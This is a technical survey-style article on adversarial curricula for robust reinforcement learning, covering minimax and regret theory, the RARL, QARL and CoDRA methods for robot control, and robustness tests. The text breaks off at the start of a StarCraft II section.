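# Adversarial curricula for robust reinforcement learning in two-player zero-sum games

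## Zero-sum games, regret and what counts as robustness

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. These agents tend to overfit, so they do well in their training conditions but can fail in conditions that differ only a little. Adversarial curricula are one family of remedies. A teacher keeps choosing opponents, disturbances or surroundings that the agent handles badly, moving on to others once the agent learns to handle them. Researchers have tried this with simulated robots, StarCraft II, mazes, race tracks, physics tasks, Go and language models.

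The *student* is the agent that should become robust (papers also call it the protagonist, the main agent or the victim). The *teacher* produces challenges for the student, and can be another learning agent, a fixed selection rule or a language model. When the teacher gains exactly what the student loses, the two are playing a zero-sum game. Game theory then gives training a target, which is a policy that guarantees a minimum result against every opponent the game allows. Whether training gets close to that target is an open question, because the student may only learn to beat the challenges its teacher produced.

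### Policies, Markov games and the minimax theorem

A *policy* assigns a probability to each action based on what the agent observes. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now. For a single learner in a fixed environment, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

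With a second player, how good a policy is depends on what the other player does. The usual model is the two-player zero-sum Markov game. In the version that Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, use for simulated robots, the game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities, a reward function, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a distribution over starting states. At each step $t$ both players observe the state and act. The environment moves to a new state, the student receives a reward $r_t$, and the other player receives $-r_t$. If the student follows policy $\mu$ and the other player follows $\nu$, the student's expected return over $H$ steps is

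$$J(\mu,\nu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The student tries to maximize $J$ and the other player tries to minimize it. A *best response* to $\mu$ is a policy $\nu$ that minimizes $J$ while $\mu$ stays fixed. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

If the student has to announce its policy first and the opponent picks a best response to it, the most the student can secure is $\max_\mu \min_\nu J$. If the opponent has to announce first, the student can get $\min_\nu \max_\mu J$. Moving second never hurts, so the first value is at most the second. In rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, the two values are −1 and 1 if each player must commit to a single move. If the players may randomise, both values are 0, because a player who picks each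 move with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any opponent.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomising closes this gap in every finite two-player zero-sum game:

$$\max_\mu \min_\nu J(\mu,\nu) = \min_\nu \max_\mu J(\mu,\nu) = v^*.$$

The policies here are *mixed strategies*, or probability distributions over fixed ("pure") strategies, and $v^*$ is the value of the game. A student that plays its equilibrium strategy earns at least $v^*$ on average against every opponent, including those it has never faced.

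That guarantee is the theoretical case for adversarial training, but it covers only the opponents that the game allows. For example, if a walking robot plays an equilibrium strategy in a game where the adversary can push its foot with up to some maximum force, the guarantee covers those pushes but not icy ground.

### Exploitability

Away from equilibrium, the natural question is how much a policy can lose. The *exploitability* of $\mu$ is its shortfall against a best-responding opponent, compared with the value of the game:

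$$v^* - \min_\nu J(\mu,\nu).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has exploitability 1, since paper beats it every time and the game's value is 0. Playing each move with equal probability has exploitability 0. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the shortfall over both players' policies. In a zero-sum game the two players' values cancel, so the average can be computed without knowing $v^*$.

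An agent can be highly exploitable without its match results showing it. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on Leduc poker, a toy poker game small enough for exact calculation. It lost 0.72 per game to CFR+, an algorithm that approximates equilibrium play. Exact best responses won about 2.39 per game against it, averaged over the two seats, slightly more than the 2.37 they won against a player choosing actions at random. CFR+ plays safely and does not target the other player's mistakes, so its winnings are a poor measure of how large those mistakes are.

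### Why deep networks lose the guarantee

Von Neumann's theorem concerns finite games with mixed strategies. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) examines games whose players are neural networks. Maurice Sion's 1958 theorem covers continuous choices, but it requires the payoff to be concave in the maximising player's choice and convex in the minimising player's, and both sets of choices to be convex and compact (roughly, without holes or dents, and bounded). A neural network's choice is its vector of weights, and the payoff lacks this concave-convex shape as a function of the weights. Two weight vectors can each encode a good policy while their average encodes a bad one. There may therefore be no single pair of networks in equilibrium.

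If the players randomise over whole networks, a mixed equilibrium always exists, even when the payoff is not convex-concave. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) draws this result from Glicksberg's 1952 theorem. However, *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) points out that such an equilibrium could be a distribution over thousands of deep networks, which would be too unwieldy to use. If only one pair of networks is trained, there may be no equilibrium for training to converge to.

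Gidel and colleagues are more optimistic. They observe that the payoff often has the right shape as a function of what the networks do, even though it has the wrong shape as a function of their weights. The probability that one policy beats another is linear in each policy, if "averaging" two policies means flipping a coin at the start of the game to choose which one to play. They then argue that an equilibrium exists among mixtures of networks, that a fairly small mixture comes close to it, and that a single larger network can imitate a small mixture, for instance by taking a random input that selects its style of play. This gives an approximate equilibrium between two networks of limited capacity.

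This establishes that an equilibrium exists, but training may not reach it. Suppose the student controls a number $x$ and the teacher a number $y$, with payoff $xy$ to the student. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. If both players repeatedly take a gradient step of size 0.1 in their own favour, $x$ moves by $0.1y$ and $y$ by $-0.1x$, so the pair circles the equilibrium while its distance from it grows by about half a percent per step. After a hundred steps it is 64% further away. This payoff satisfies Sion's conditions on a bounded square, and better algorithms do solve this case. Similar problems occur in larger games. *ApproxED* (2023) reports that earlier methods for finding equilibria usually cycle or diverge, and self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, can also cycle.

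When payoffs are not convex-concave, the difficulty is not specific to particular algorithms. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that it is PPAD-hard to find a point where neither player can improve by more than a small $\epsilon$ to first order, even when each player's choices range freely over a box. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method, and it includes computing Nash equilibria in general games. Ordinary loss minimisation is easier because each step can lower the loss, which gives a measure of progress. Gradient steps by two opposed players have no such number to lower, which fits with their tendency to cycle. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) extends the hardness result to quadratic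 payoffs in which each variable appears in at most three terms.

These worst-case results rule out an efficient method for all such games, unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy, but a particular robot task could still be tractable. Training both players until their curves flatten doesn't prove that they have reached an equilibrium, so researchers still have to test the student.

### What the teacher controls

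So far the other player has been an abstract $\nu$. In practice a teacher can control at least three kinds of thing: an opponent in a game, a disturbance such as a force on a robot's body, or the environment itself.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the *underspecified environment*. It adds a set $\Theta$ of free parameters to a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent that sees only part of the state, as a robot in a maze sees only nearby walls. The parameters enter the transition function, so the next state depends on them as well as on the current state and action. In a navigation task they might be the positions of the obstacles. Fixing them gives a *level*, for example one maze. The developer supplies the range of possible levels, and the teacher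 chooses which ones the student will meet.

Dennis and colleagues let the parameters change at every time step, so a sequence of forces on a robot also counts as a setting of the environment. This makes levels and disturbances harder to distinguish, but an opponent differs from both mainly because it can react. In one of Dennis and colleagues' experiments, the teacher applies torques to a simulated hopping robot but observes only the time step, so it cannot respond to a stumble. The adversary in Reddi and colleagues' Markov game observes the same state as the student and can push when the robot is off balance.

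Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, treats robustness to levels and robustness to other agents as separate demands because another agent, unlike a maze, can change its behaviour in response to the student during an episode. In a two-player zero-sum game, he asks that the student perform well against any opponent in any level.

### Three rules for choosing under ignorance

If the developer doesn't know which levels the student will face after training, what makes one policy better than another? Decision theorists call this a decision under ignorance. Dennis and colleagues match three classical answers to three ways of training:

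- The principle of insufficient reason, from Laplace, treats all possibilities as equally likely and picks the policy with the best average. *Domain randomisation*, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution whatever the student can do, puts this into practice.
- The maximin rule, from Abraham Wald, picks the policy whose worst return is highest. The matching teacher looks for levels that make the student's return as low as possible.
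- Minimax regret, from Leonard Savage, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The matching teacher looks for high-regret levels.

*Regret* on a level is the best return achievable there minus the return the student gets. Writing $U_\theta(\pi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$,

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} U_\theta(\pi') - U_\theta(\pi).$$

A small example with three kinds of level and two candidate policies shows how the three rules differ. Policy A heads straight for the goal, which works perfectly in open levels but is useless in a maze. Policy B explores carefully, so it wastes some time in open levels.

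| | Open level | Maze | Unsolvable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable return | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Return of A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return of B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Regret of A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Regret of B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a generator places walls at random. This seldom produces a maze, so assume that 90% of its levels are open, 5% are mazes and 5% are unsolvable. Policy A then averages 0.90 and policy B averages 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.67. Domain randomisation therefore selects A, even though A never solves a maze.

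Maximin ranks the two policies equally because both have a worst return of 0, on the unsolvable level. The problem is worse in training, because a teacher rewarded for the student's failure will keep producing that level, and the student learns nothing from it. If the developer could delete unsolvable levels by hand, maximin would pick B (worst return 0.7 against 0), so the rule can work when a separate constraint keeps the teacher from producing such levels.

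The unsolvable level doesn't affect the minimax regret comparison, because no better result was possible there and regret is therefore zero. A's largest regret is 0.8 and B's is 0.3, so B is better by this criterion.

Dennis and colleagues give two payoff tables in which the other two rules fail more badly. In the first, one policy scores 0 on both of two levels and the other scores 100 and −1. Maximin selects the policy that always scores 0, because the other's worst score is one point lower. In the second, one policy scores 75 on each of five levels, while five alternatives each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. If 75 counts as success, only the first policy always succeeds, but each alternative has a higher average, 80. For any distribution over the five levels, at least one alternative averages 80 or more. Minimax regret selects the right policy in both tables. More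 generally, they prove that it selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that the gap between success and failure is wider than the spread of rewards within either class.

They also prove that the link between teachers and decision rules extends well beyond these three. A teacher here is a function from the student's current policy to a distribution over levels. In a finite environment, such a function can represent any ranking of deterministic policies that meets two weak conditions. If one policy's worst outcome is better than another's best, the ranking must not put the second policy above the first. It must also rank policies equally if they are certain to produce the same outcome. So a developer who chooses a teacher also chooses, perhaps unknowingly, a rule for making decisions under ignorance.

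Minimax regret also has drawbacks. It ignores how common each level is. If 90% of the levels in deployment are open, B gives up 0.23 of average return to do better on rare mazes, and a developer who knows those frequencies should probably just train on them. Dennis and colleagues grant that automatic environment design may be unnecessary where the designer has an accurate model of the test environment. Regret also depends on the best achievable return, which is rarely known outside toy examples, so every practical method has to estimate it. Finally, adding a third policy can reverse the ranking of the first two. If the third policy earns 2.0 on the open level and nothing elsewhere, A's largest regret rises to 1.0 and B's to 1.3, so A now ranks above B.

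### The example as a game

Regret also makes the choice of levels a zero-sum game, in which the teacher's reward is the student's regret and the student tries to keep that regret small. With pure strategies, the regret depends on who moves first. If the teacher commits to a level first, the student picks the right policy for it and regret is 0. If the student commits first, its best choice is B, and regret is 0.3.

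Mixing closes this gap, as von Neumann's theorem requires. If the student plays A with probability $q$ and B otherwise, its expected regret is $0.3(1-q)$ on the open level and $0.8q$ in the maze. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives $q = 3/11$, or about 27%. If the teacher picks the open level with probability $p$ and the maze otherwise, expected regret is $0.8(1-p)$ for A and $0.3p$ for B. These are equal at $p = 8/11$, or about 73%. Both calculations give a regret of $2.4/11$, about 0.22. The teacher never picks the unsolvable level, where regret is zero.

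The teacher usually shows the open level, even though the student has less to lose there, because if it showed the maze more than 27% of the time, the student's best response would be to always play B, and the teacher's average payoff would fall below 0.22.

The mixed solution also shows that a policy with lower worst-case regret can be less reliable, since the mixture has lower worst-case regret than B alone but fails 27% of mazes, while B solves them all. This doesn't contradict the theorem about success, because the theorem assumes that every achievable reward falls clearly into success or failure, and the mixture's expected return of 0.58 in the maze falls between the two. Dennis and colleagues prove that the student plays a minimax-regret policy at equilibrium in a game of this kind, but the difficulties above may keep training from reaching that equilibrium.

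### Four tests of robustness

Since neither a flat training curve nor a good match record settles the matter, claims of robustness rest on tests of the finished student. There are four common ones, in rough order of how much they can establish about opponents:

1. Play the student against the adversary from its own training, where an *adversary* is an agent trained to make the student fail. A good score shows that the student learned something. But it had every opportunity to adapt to that adversary's habits.
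2. Put the student in levels or physics it never trained on, without further learning (*zero-shot transfer*). Dennis and colleagues tested their maze students on hand-designed mazes, and their hopping robot on changed mass and friction.
3. Play the student against unseen opponents, such as agents from separate training runs or from other methods. Their habits are new to the student, but none of them learned by looking for this student's weaknesses.
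4. Freeze the student and train a *fresh adversary* against it.

The fresh adversary is the closest practical substitute for exploitability. Computing an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree, which is infeasible in a game like no-limit Texas Hold'em, with its roughly $10^{160}$ decision points. Once the student is frozen, however, it is part of the environment, so finding a best response becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Timbers and colleagues approached this problem by combining reinforcement learning with a search that has access to the frozen agent's policy. On Leduc poker, where they could compute exact exploitability for comparison, their adversaries recovered between 86% and nearly 100% of it. The adversaries also learned to exploit a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, that the researchers had trained themselves.

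A fresh adversary can prove that a weakness exists but not that there is none. In a simplified two-player Texas Hold'em, Timbers and colleagues' method found only 69% of the exploitability of a player that calls every bet, while a hand-written poker heuristic found almost all of it. A fresh adversary's failure therefore has to be interpreted in light of how much training it had and what it could see of the student. Exploitability also doesn't show how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess program with one obscure losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, since a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also looking at how much training the adversary needed, which would tell the two programs apart.

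A good result on unseen levels doesn't substitute for a good result against a fresh adversary, because the two tests measure different things. Held-out levels measure average performance over the levels the evaluators chose, which don't react to the student. A fresh adversary searches for the student's worst case within the moves the game allows. In the hopping-robot experiment, the teacher applied torques during training, and the test varied mass and friction. A good score on that test is evidence that practice against torques carries over to a heavier body or a slippery floor, but it is almost no evidence of how the same frozen policy would fare against a newly trained adversary that applies torques and can see when the robot is about to land.

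## Robot control against a disturbing force: RARL and its curricula

A control policy trained in a simulator meets slightly different physics on a real robot, because the robot's masses, friction and motors never exactly match the simulated ones. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) proposed preparing the policy for these differences by training it against an adversary that pushes on the simulated robot. The later methods in this section either build on RARL or try to avoid its problems.

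### Modelling errors as forces

The proposal rests on some elementary mechanics. Suppose a body has mass $m$ in the simulator and $m + \Delta m$ in reality. Under a total force $F$, its acceleration $a$ satisfies $(m + \Delta m)a = F$, or equivalently

$$ma = F - \Delta m\,a.$$

The heavier body therefore moves as the simulated one would if an extra force of $-\Delta m\,a$ acted on it. Higher friction likewise acts like an extra force at the contact points, opposing the motion. Pinto and colleagues hypothesize that a policy that can withstand all disturbing forces will also withstand changes in mass and friction, so the designer doesn't have to list everything that might differ.

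There are too many possible forces to sample them all, so a second policy, the adversary, learns which ones do harm. In this zero-sum Markov game, the student drives the joints and the adversary applies forces at fixed points on the body. The student learns for some iterations while the adversary stays fixed, then the adversary learns while the student stays fixed, and the cycle repeats. The adversary has to keep learning because the student could overfit to a fixed one.

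RARL's adversary is a maximin teacher because its reward is the student's failure, whereas PAIRED's hopping-robot experiment rewarded the teacher for regret. A maximin teacher drifts towards impossible tasks, and a hard enough push will topple any robot, so RARL depends on a cap on the adversary's force. Pinto and colleagues treat the cap as an adjustable parameter. They aim for a high conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of conditions, and a higher cap corresponds to a smaller $\alpha$. RARL reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning when the cap is zero, and they warn that learning becomes unstable when the cap is very high.

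### The 2017 tests

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The adversary pushed on the pole of an inverted pendulum, the centre of a swimmer, the foot of a one-legged hopper, both feet of a two-legged walker, and the torso and feet of a "half-cheetah". Both players learned with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), and the baseline was TRPO with no adversary. Results in these tasks vary a lot with the random seed, so the researchers trained 50 policies per task.

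With no disturbance at test time, RARL had the higher average return on four tasks and tied on the pendulum. The returns of each method's best policy were closer. RARL's best policy scored higher on the half-cheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and the walker (5,854 against 5,418), and very slightly lower on the hopper and the swimmer. RARL's higher averages on those last two tasks probably came from having fewer bad runs.

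The transfer tests changed mass and friction after training at standard values. RARL's policies kept more of their return than the baseline's on four tasks when mass changed and on three when friction changed. When both changed together, on the hopper and half-cheetah, RARL did better for most combinations.

The adversary's behaviour suggests why practice against forces might carry over to changes in friction. When the hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary learned to push upward, which reduces friction. The student was in effect practising on a slippery floor, although the friction coefficient was unchanged. On the pendulum task, the adversary tilted an already tilting pole further. If the pole was upright and the cart was moving fast, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to stay under the pole and could run off its track.

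The paper also includes an early test against a fresh adversary, in which RARL's policies performed better than the baseline's. Pinto and colleagues attribute this to RARL having trained against similar adversaries, so the result concerns forces similar to those used in training.

### Why alternating training can fail

Later researchers found RARL less dependable. As in any game between neural networks, the payoff isn't concave-convex in the networks' weights, so alternating updates may never converge to an equilibrium. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) also point out that for systems that are hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller. An adversary can knock a walker over with one well-timed push, while the controller has to coordinate six joints at every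 step. If the adversary becomes good first, the controller falls in nearly every episode and gets little experience that could help it learn to walk. Zhai and colleagues add that such an adversary can even make the controller less robust.

The alternating scheme can fail even without neural networks. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to linear-quadratic control, the textbook setting in which the system is linear and costs are squares. Their example has a single number $x$ as its state:

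$$x_{t+1} = 2.7x_t - 0.45u_t - 0.15w_t.$$

The student chooses $u = -Kx$ and the adversary chooses $w = -Lx$, so each step multiplies the state by $2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L$. The state shrinks to zero if this factor lies between −1 and 1, and grows without limit if it lies outside that range. The student's cost per step is $x^2 + u^2 - 2.0736w^2$. The last term penalizes the adversary for using force, which replaces a hard cap on that force.

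Suppose the student starts at $K = -4.6$. Without a disturbance the factor is 0.63, which looks safe. If $K$ stays fixed while the adversary improves, $L$ rises and the factor $0.63 + 0.15L$ approaches 1, which it reaches at $L \approx 2.47$. The penalty on force is too small to stop this, because the student's loss grows without limit as the factor nears 1. The adversary therefore has no best response, and its updates lead into the unstable region.

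The scheme still fails from a better starting point. At $K = -6.6$ the adversary has a best response, $L \approx -2.56$, and the system stays stable. But if the adversary is then held fixed while the student improves, the student itself destabilises the system. The adversary now incurs a penalty of about $13.6x^2$ per step, which is subtracted from the student's cost. Once $K$ rises above about −3.55, this penalty exceeds the student's own costs, so the student does better the longer the state stays large. Its updates move $K$ towards −2.92, where the factor reaches 1.

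Both failures occur with exact gradients, so noisy data isn't the cause. To prevent them, Zhang and colleagues require the student to start from a controller that already attenuates disturbances, meaning that the total energy of the output is smaller than the weighted energy of the disturbance. The adversary then computes its full best response before each small step by the student. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps the system stable and converges to the equilibrium. They also give a method for repairing a bad starting point. Applying this method to $K = -4.6$ was enough to make even simple simultaneous updates converge.

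The proof covers only linear systems. The counterexamples rely on unlimited disturbances, so they don't transfer directly to RARL's simulated robots, where the disturbing force has a hard cap. But they show that alternating training by itself has no guarantee, even in one dimension.

### QARL: an adversary that starts out careless

If the adversary gets good too quickly, one answer is to hold it back. Reddi and colleagues do this by making it choose partly at random, and then reducing the randomness as the student improves. They call the method Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL). It adds two terms to the usual minimax objective:

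$$\max_\mu \min_\nu \; J(\mu,\nu) + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\mu) - \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\nu).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of a policy, a measure of how random its choices are, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are called temperatures. The adversary $\nu$ minimises the objective, so the term $-\alpha\mathcal{H}(\nu)$ rewards it for acting randomly. A higher $\alpha$ gives randomness more weight relative to harm.

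The solution is a *quantal response equilibrium*, a concept that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 for games whose players make mistakes. Instead of always picking a best response, players pick better actions more often than worse ones, and each responds to the other's actual, error-prone behaviour. The adversary's choice in state $s$ follows

$$\nu^*(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(-J_{\mu^*}(s,a)/\alpha\right),$$

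where $J_{\mu^*}(s,a)$ is the student's return if the adversary takes action $a$.

The temperature $\alpha$ sets how rational the adversary is. For example, an adversary that can either lower the student's return by 1 or do nothing picks the harmful action with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\alpha})$. This probability is 0.525 at temperature 10, 0.731 at temperature 1, and 0.99995 at temperature 0.1. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the adversary becomes the fully rational one of RARL. It acts purely at random as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, and the student then faces an ordinary learning problem with some noise.

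Whether a temperature is high depends on how much a single push matters. In Reddi and colleagues' experiments, the mean temperature started at 0.05 and the target was 0.001. At 0.05, the adversary chooses a push that leaves the student 0.05 worse off over a harmless one 73% of the time, and at 0.001 it practically always does.

Forces are continuous, so the exact formula would require an integral over every possible push. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, already learns policies of approximately this exponential form, and QARL uses it for both players. Each network also receives the adversary's temperature as an input, so a single adversary network can play at many levels of rationality. One iteration of training then goes as follows:

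1. Draw several temperatures from a probability distribution.
2. Play episodes at each temperature and train the adversary on them.
3. Play further episodes and train the student.
4. Estimate the student's return and shift the distribution of temperatures.

The last step produces the curriculum. Writing $p_\omega$ for the new distribution, $p_{\omega'}$ for the old one and $p^*$ for a target concentrated near zero, QARL solves

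$$\min_\omega D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\omega \,\|\, p^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim p_\omega}[J] \ge \xi, \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\omega \,\|\, p_{\omega'}) \le \epsilon.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one distribution is from another. Each update moves the temperature distribution as close to full rationality as possible while keeping the student's expected return above a threshold $\xi$ and limiting how much the distribution changes at once. In a training run on a hopping task, the temperature fell while the student's return was above $\xi$ and stayed the same or rose when the return was below it.

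The threshold is low. For the hopper it is 5, and Reddi and colleagues describe any policy below that as catastrophically poor. The rule therefore protects the student from collapse but doesn't require it to master one adversary before facing a more rational one. The limit $\epsilon$ needed some tuning, because a small value left the adversary still not fully rational when training ended, while a large value changed the adversary's behaviour too abruptly for the student to adapt, and the curriculum stalled.

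### Limiting force instead of rationality

A more obvious way to hold an adversary back is to limit its strength. Curriculum Adversarial Training (CAT), which Junru Sheng and colleagues proposed in 2022, raises the adversary's strength on a fixed schedule. In Reddi and colleagues' version, the adversary has no force for the first 40 of 200 training iterations, then strengthens linearly to full force at iteration 160. CAT's adversary finds harmful disturbances by gradient descent rather than with a trained network and, unlike RARL's, acts through the student's own controls.

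Reddi and colleagues also built a comparison method, Force Curriculum, which uses QARL's threshold rule but raises the cap on force instead of lowering the temperature. Another comparison method, MixedNE-LD, has no curriculum and adds noise to the learning updates to help training escape poor local solutions.

They compared all of these on 15 MuJoCo tasks with 10 seeds each, using SAC trained without an adversary as the baseline. They tested each frozen student against a fresh adversary, as researchers later did with defended Go programs. In a separate test, they changed properties such as mass and friction and ran the students without an adversary. The table gives the average change relative to SAC. The "performance" column appears to be the return against the new adversary, though the paper's discussion of these results also refers to nominal performance.

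| Method | Performance | Robustness to changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force Curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |

On this reading, four of the five adversarially trained students did worse against a new adversary than students trained without one. Even QARL gained only 4.2% against a new adversary, and its large gain came when the physics changed. One would expect nearly the reverse from a method that solves a minimax game, since the equilibrium guarantee applies to adversaries and doesn't directly cover changes in mass.

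The RARL result also seems to conflict with the 2017 paper, where RARL beat its baseline on both kinds of test. The two studies used different learning algorithms and versions of the tasks, and Reddi and colleagues deliberately chose strong forces, which they say hindered the competing methods' learning. RARL did notably badly on a version of the cartpole task with sparse rewards, where the adversary could easily keep the student from reaching any reward.

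The threshold rule alone can't explain QARL's lead, since Force Curriculum uses the same rule and was slightly less robust than plain SAC. One possible reason a strong but careless adversary trains the student better than a precise but weak one is that it applies large forces from the beginning, while the weak one applies only small forces until late in training. Reddi and colleagues don't test this explanation.

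They also built a maze in which a four-legged robot has to cross a windy zone to reach its goal, with the adversary controlling the wind. RARL settled on a poor policy. QARL's student learned a gait that anchors one leg to the ground while the others move forward. The researchers then tested the students with up to four times the wind force used in training. At the highest force, QARL's student still reached the goal, Force Curriculum's sometimes did, and the other methods' students didn't. The test only increased the force of a familiar disturbance, so wind from another direction or a blow to a single leg might still defeat the anchoring gait.

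### Retests of RARL, and other ways to restrain the adversary

A driving study, *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), provides more evidence against plain RARL. The researchers froze each driving policy and trained an adversary to disturb its acceleration and steering. The baseline started with a high reward and no collisions, then deteriorated quickly as the adversary improved. Policies trained with RARL earned rewards similar to the baseline's. A policy trained in a non-zero-sum game had a failure rate of zero throughout.

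Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, retested RARL on two pendulum tasks with 20 seeds per method. They also introduced an alternative, CoDRA, which scores the adversary by the student's accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared size of the disturbance. The adversary gains from pushing harder only if the student's cost grows proportionally faster than the squared disturbance. The student's objective doesn't change. The ratio comes from robust control theory, but Lee and Lee note that CoDRA lacks that theory's guarantees.

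They included a control experiment that the original RARL paper lacks, in which the student trains under random forces that nobody optimised. For the tests they removed all learned adversaries, then either applied a constant sideways force or changed the masses. These are the costs on the easier task, a single pendulum, where lower is better:

| Training | No force | Force of 6 | Worst mass setting |
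|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

RARL's results were nearly the same as those of training with no disturbance. Students trained with randomised masses did best when masses changed and worst under a large force, so here the students handled best what they had practised. The exception was the students trained with random forces, which did worse under a large force than students trained with no disturbance.

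Adversarial training helped more on the harder task, a pendulum with two links. CoDRA had the lowest cost at every force, and at a force of 4 its students fell in 8% of episodes, against 54–100% for the methods in the main comparison. At a force of 6, above the adversary's cap of 5, they fell in 78% of episodes, and CoDRA's lead over RARL was only marginally significant.

Training with random forces beat RARL on this task at forces up to 2 and in eight of nine mass settings. Averaged over all the mass settings, CoDRA's lead over random-force training was too small to distinguish from noise. Part of the benefit that RARL papers credit to a learned adversary may therefore come just from training with disturbances. CoDRA was still clearly better under constant forces, with a cost of 0.62 against 2.54 at a force of 2, so learning where and when to push seems to help once the adversary is under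 control.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues proposed training against several adversaries instead of one. A student that overfits to one adversary can still lose to the others, so a population should make such overfitting harder.

Another approach is to drop the adversary and randomise the physics more selectively. *Quantification before Selection* (Xu, Ma and Li, 2022) chooses values of mass and friction for which the student's predictions of its return are least accurate, while favouring values it has rarely seen. This addresses changes in mass directly instead of through forces. However, someone has to list the parameters and their ranges in advance, which Pinto and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

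### From simulation to real robots

The main RARL, QARL and CoDRA experiments all used simulation, although the gap between simulation and reality was the original motivation. Changing the mass in a simulator tests robustness to one known error, but a real robot also has delayed signals, noisy sensors and worn joints, all at once.

The adversary is also limited because it can push only at fixed points. In the equation for the heavier body, the extra force acts on the body that gained mass, so an adversary that can push only on a walker's feet can't exactly reproduce a heavier torso. A faulty sensor is even harder to represent as a push, because it changes what the policy observes. Reddi and colleagues set the cap on the adversary's force separately for each task, from 0.0005 on a two-link arm to 600 in the windy maze. On sensitive tasks, a higher cap made the student's policy collapse entirely,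 so the size of disturbance the student prepares for partly reflects what it can survive in training rather than what a robot will meet.

Work on physical robots has increased since 2025, but much of it doesn't use a learned opponent. *Booster Gym* (2025) trained a humanoid with basic reinforcement learning and carefully designed variations in its simulated environment. The real robot regained its balance within a few steps after a sudden impact, and stayed stable when a sustained force held it back. *HAFO* (2025) applies random forces to a humanoid's end-effectors, such as its hands, during training. *ADAPT* (2026) gives the policy an explicit estimate of the external force acting on the robot. In tests on the real robot, an operator pushed its torso and shoulder, and the researchers attached weights of 1 to 4 kg to one hand. The policy did better than an otherwise identical one without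 the estimate.

Two recent projects do keep an adversarial component. *Keep on Going* (2025) uses selective adversarial training to teach humanoid robots motion skills. *HyperSim* (2026) adds simulated adversarial trajectories to the training data of a policy that handles objects. When a human operator abruptly disturbed the target object, this policy succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 25% for a policy trained on ordinary simulated data. Because the ordinary data contained no such disturbances, the comparison doesn't show that adversarial disturbances improve a policy more than random ones.

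The physical tests also don't show how the robot performs in the worst case, because an operator who shoves it a few times isn't searching for the push that would topple it. A new adversary trained against the robot would search for that push, but it would need a great many episodes, and if it were effective, most of them would end in a fall.

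## StarCraft II: training against a league of opponents

RARL's student trains against a single adversary, so training goes wrong if that adversary improves too fast. In a competitive game, the teacher can instead keep many opponents from different stages of training and choose which one the student plays next. This choice changes as the student learns to beat them, so the opponents form a curriculum.

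The best-known example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) present in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and each sees only what their own units can see. A player has roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and a game lasts about ten minutes. No army is best against all others, and DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) compares three of the game's units to rock, paper and scissors.

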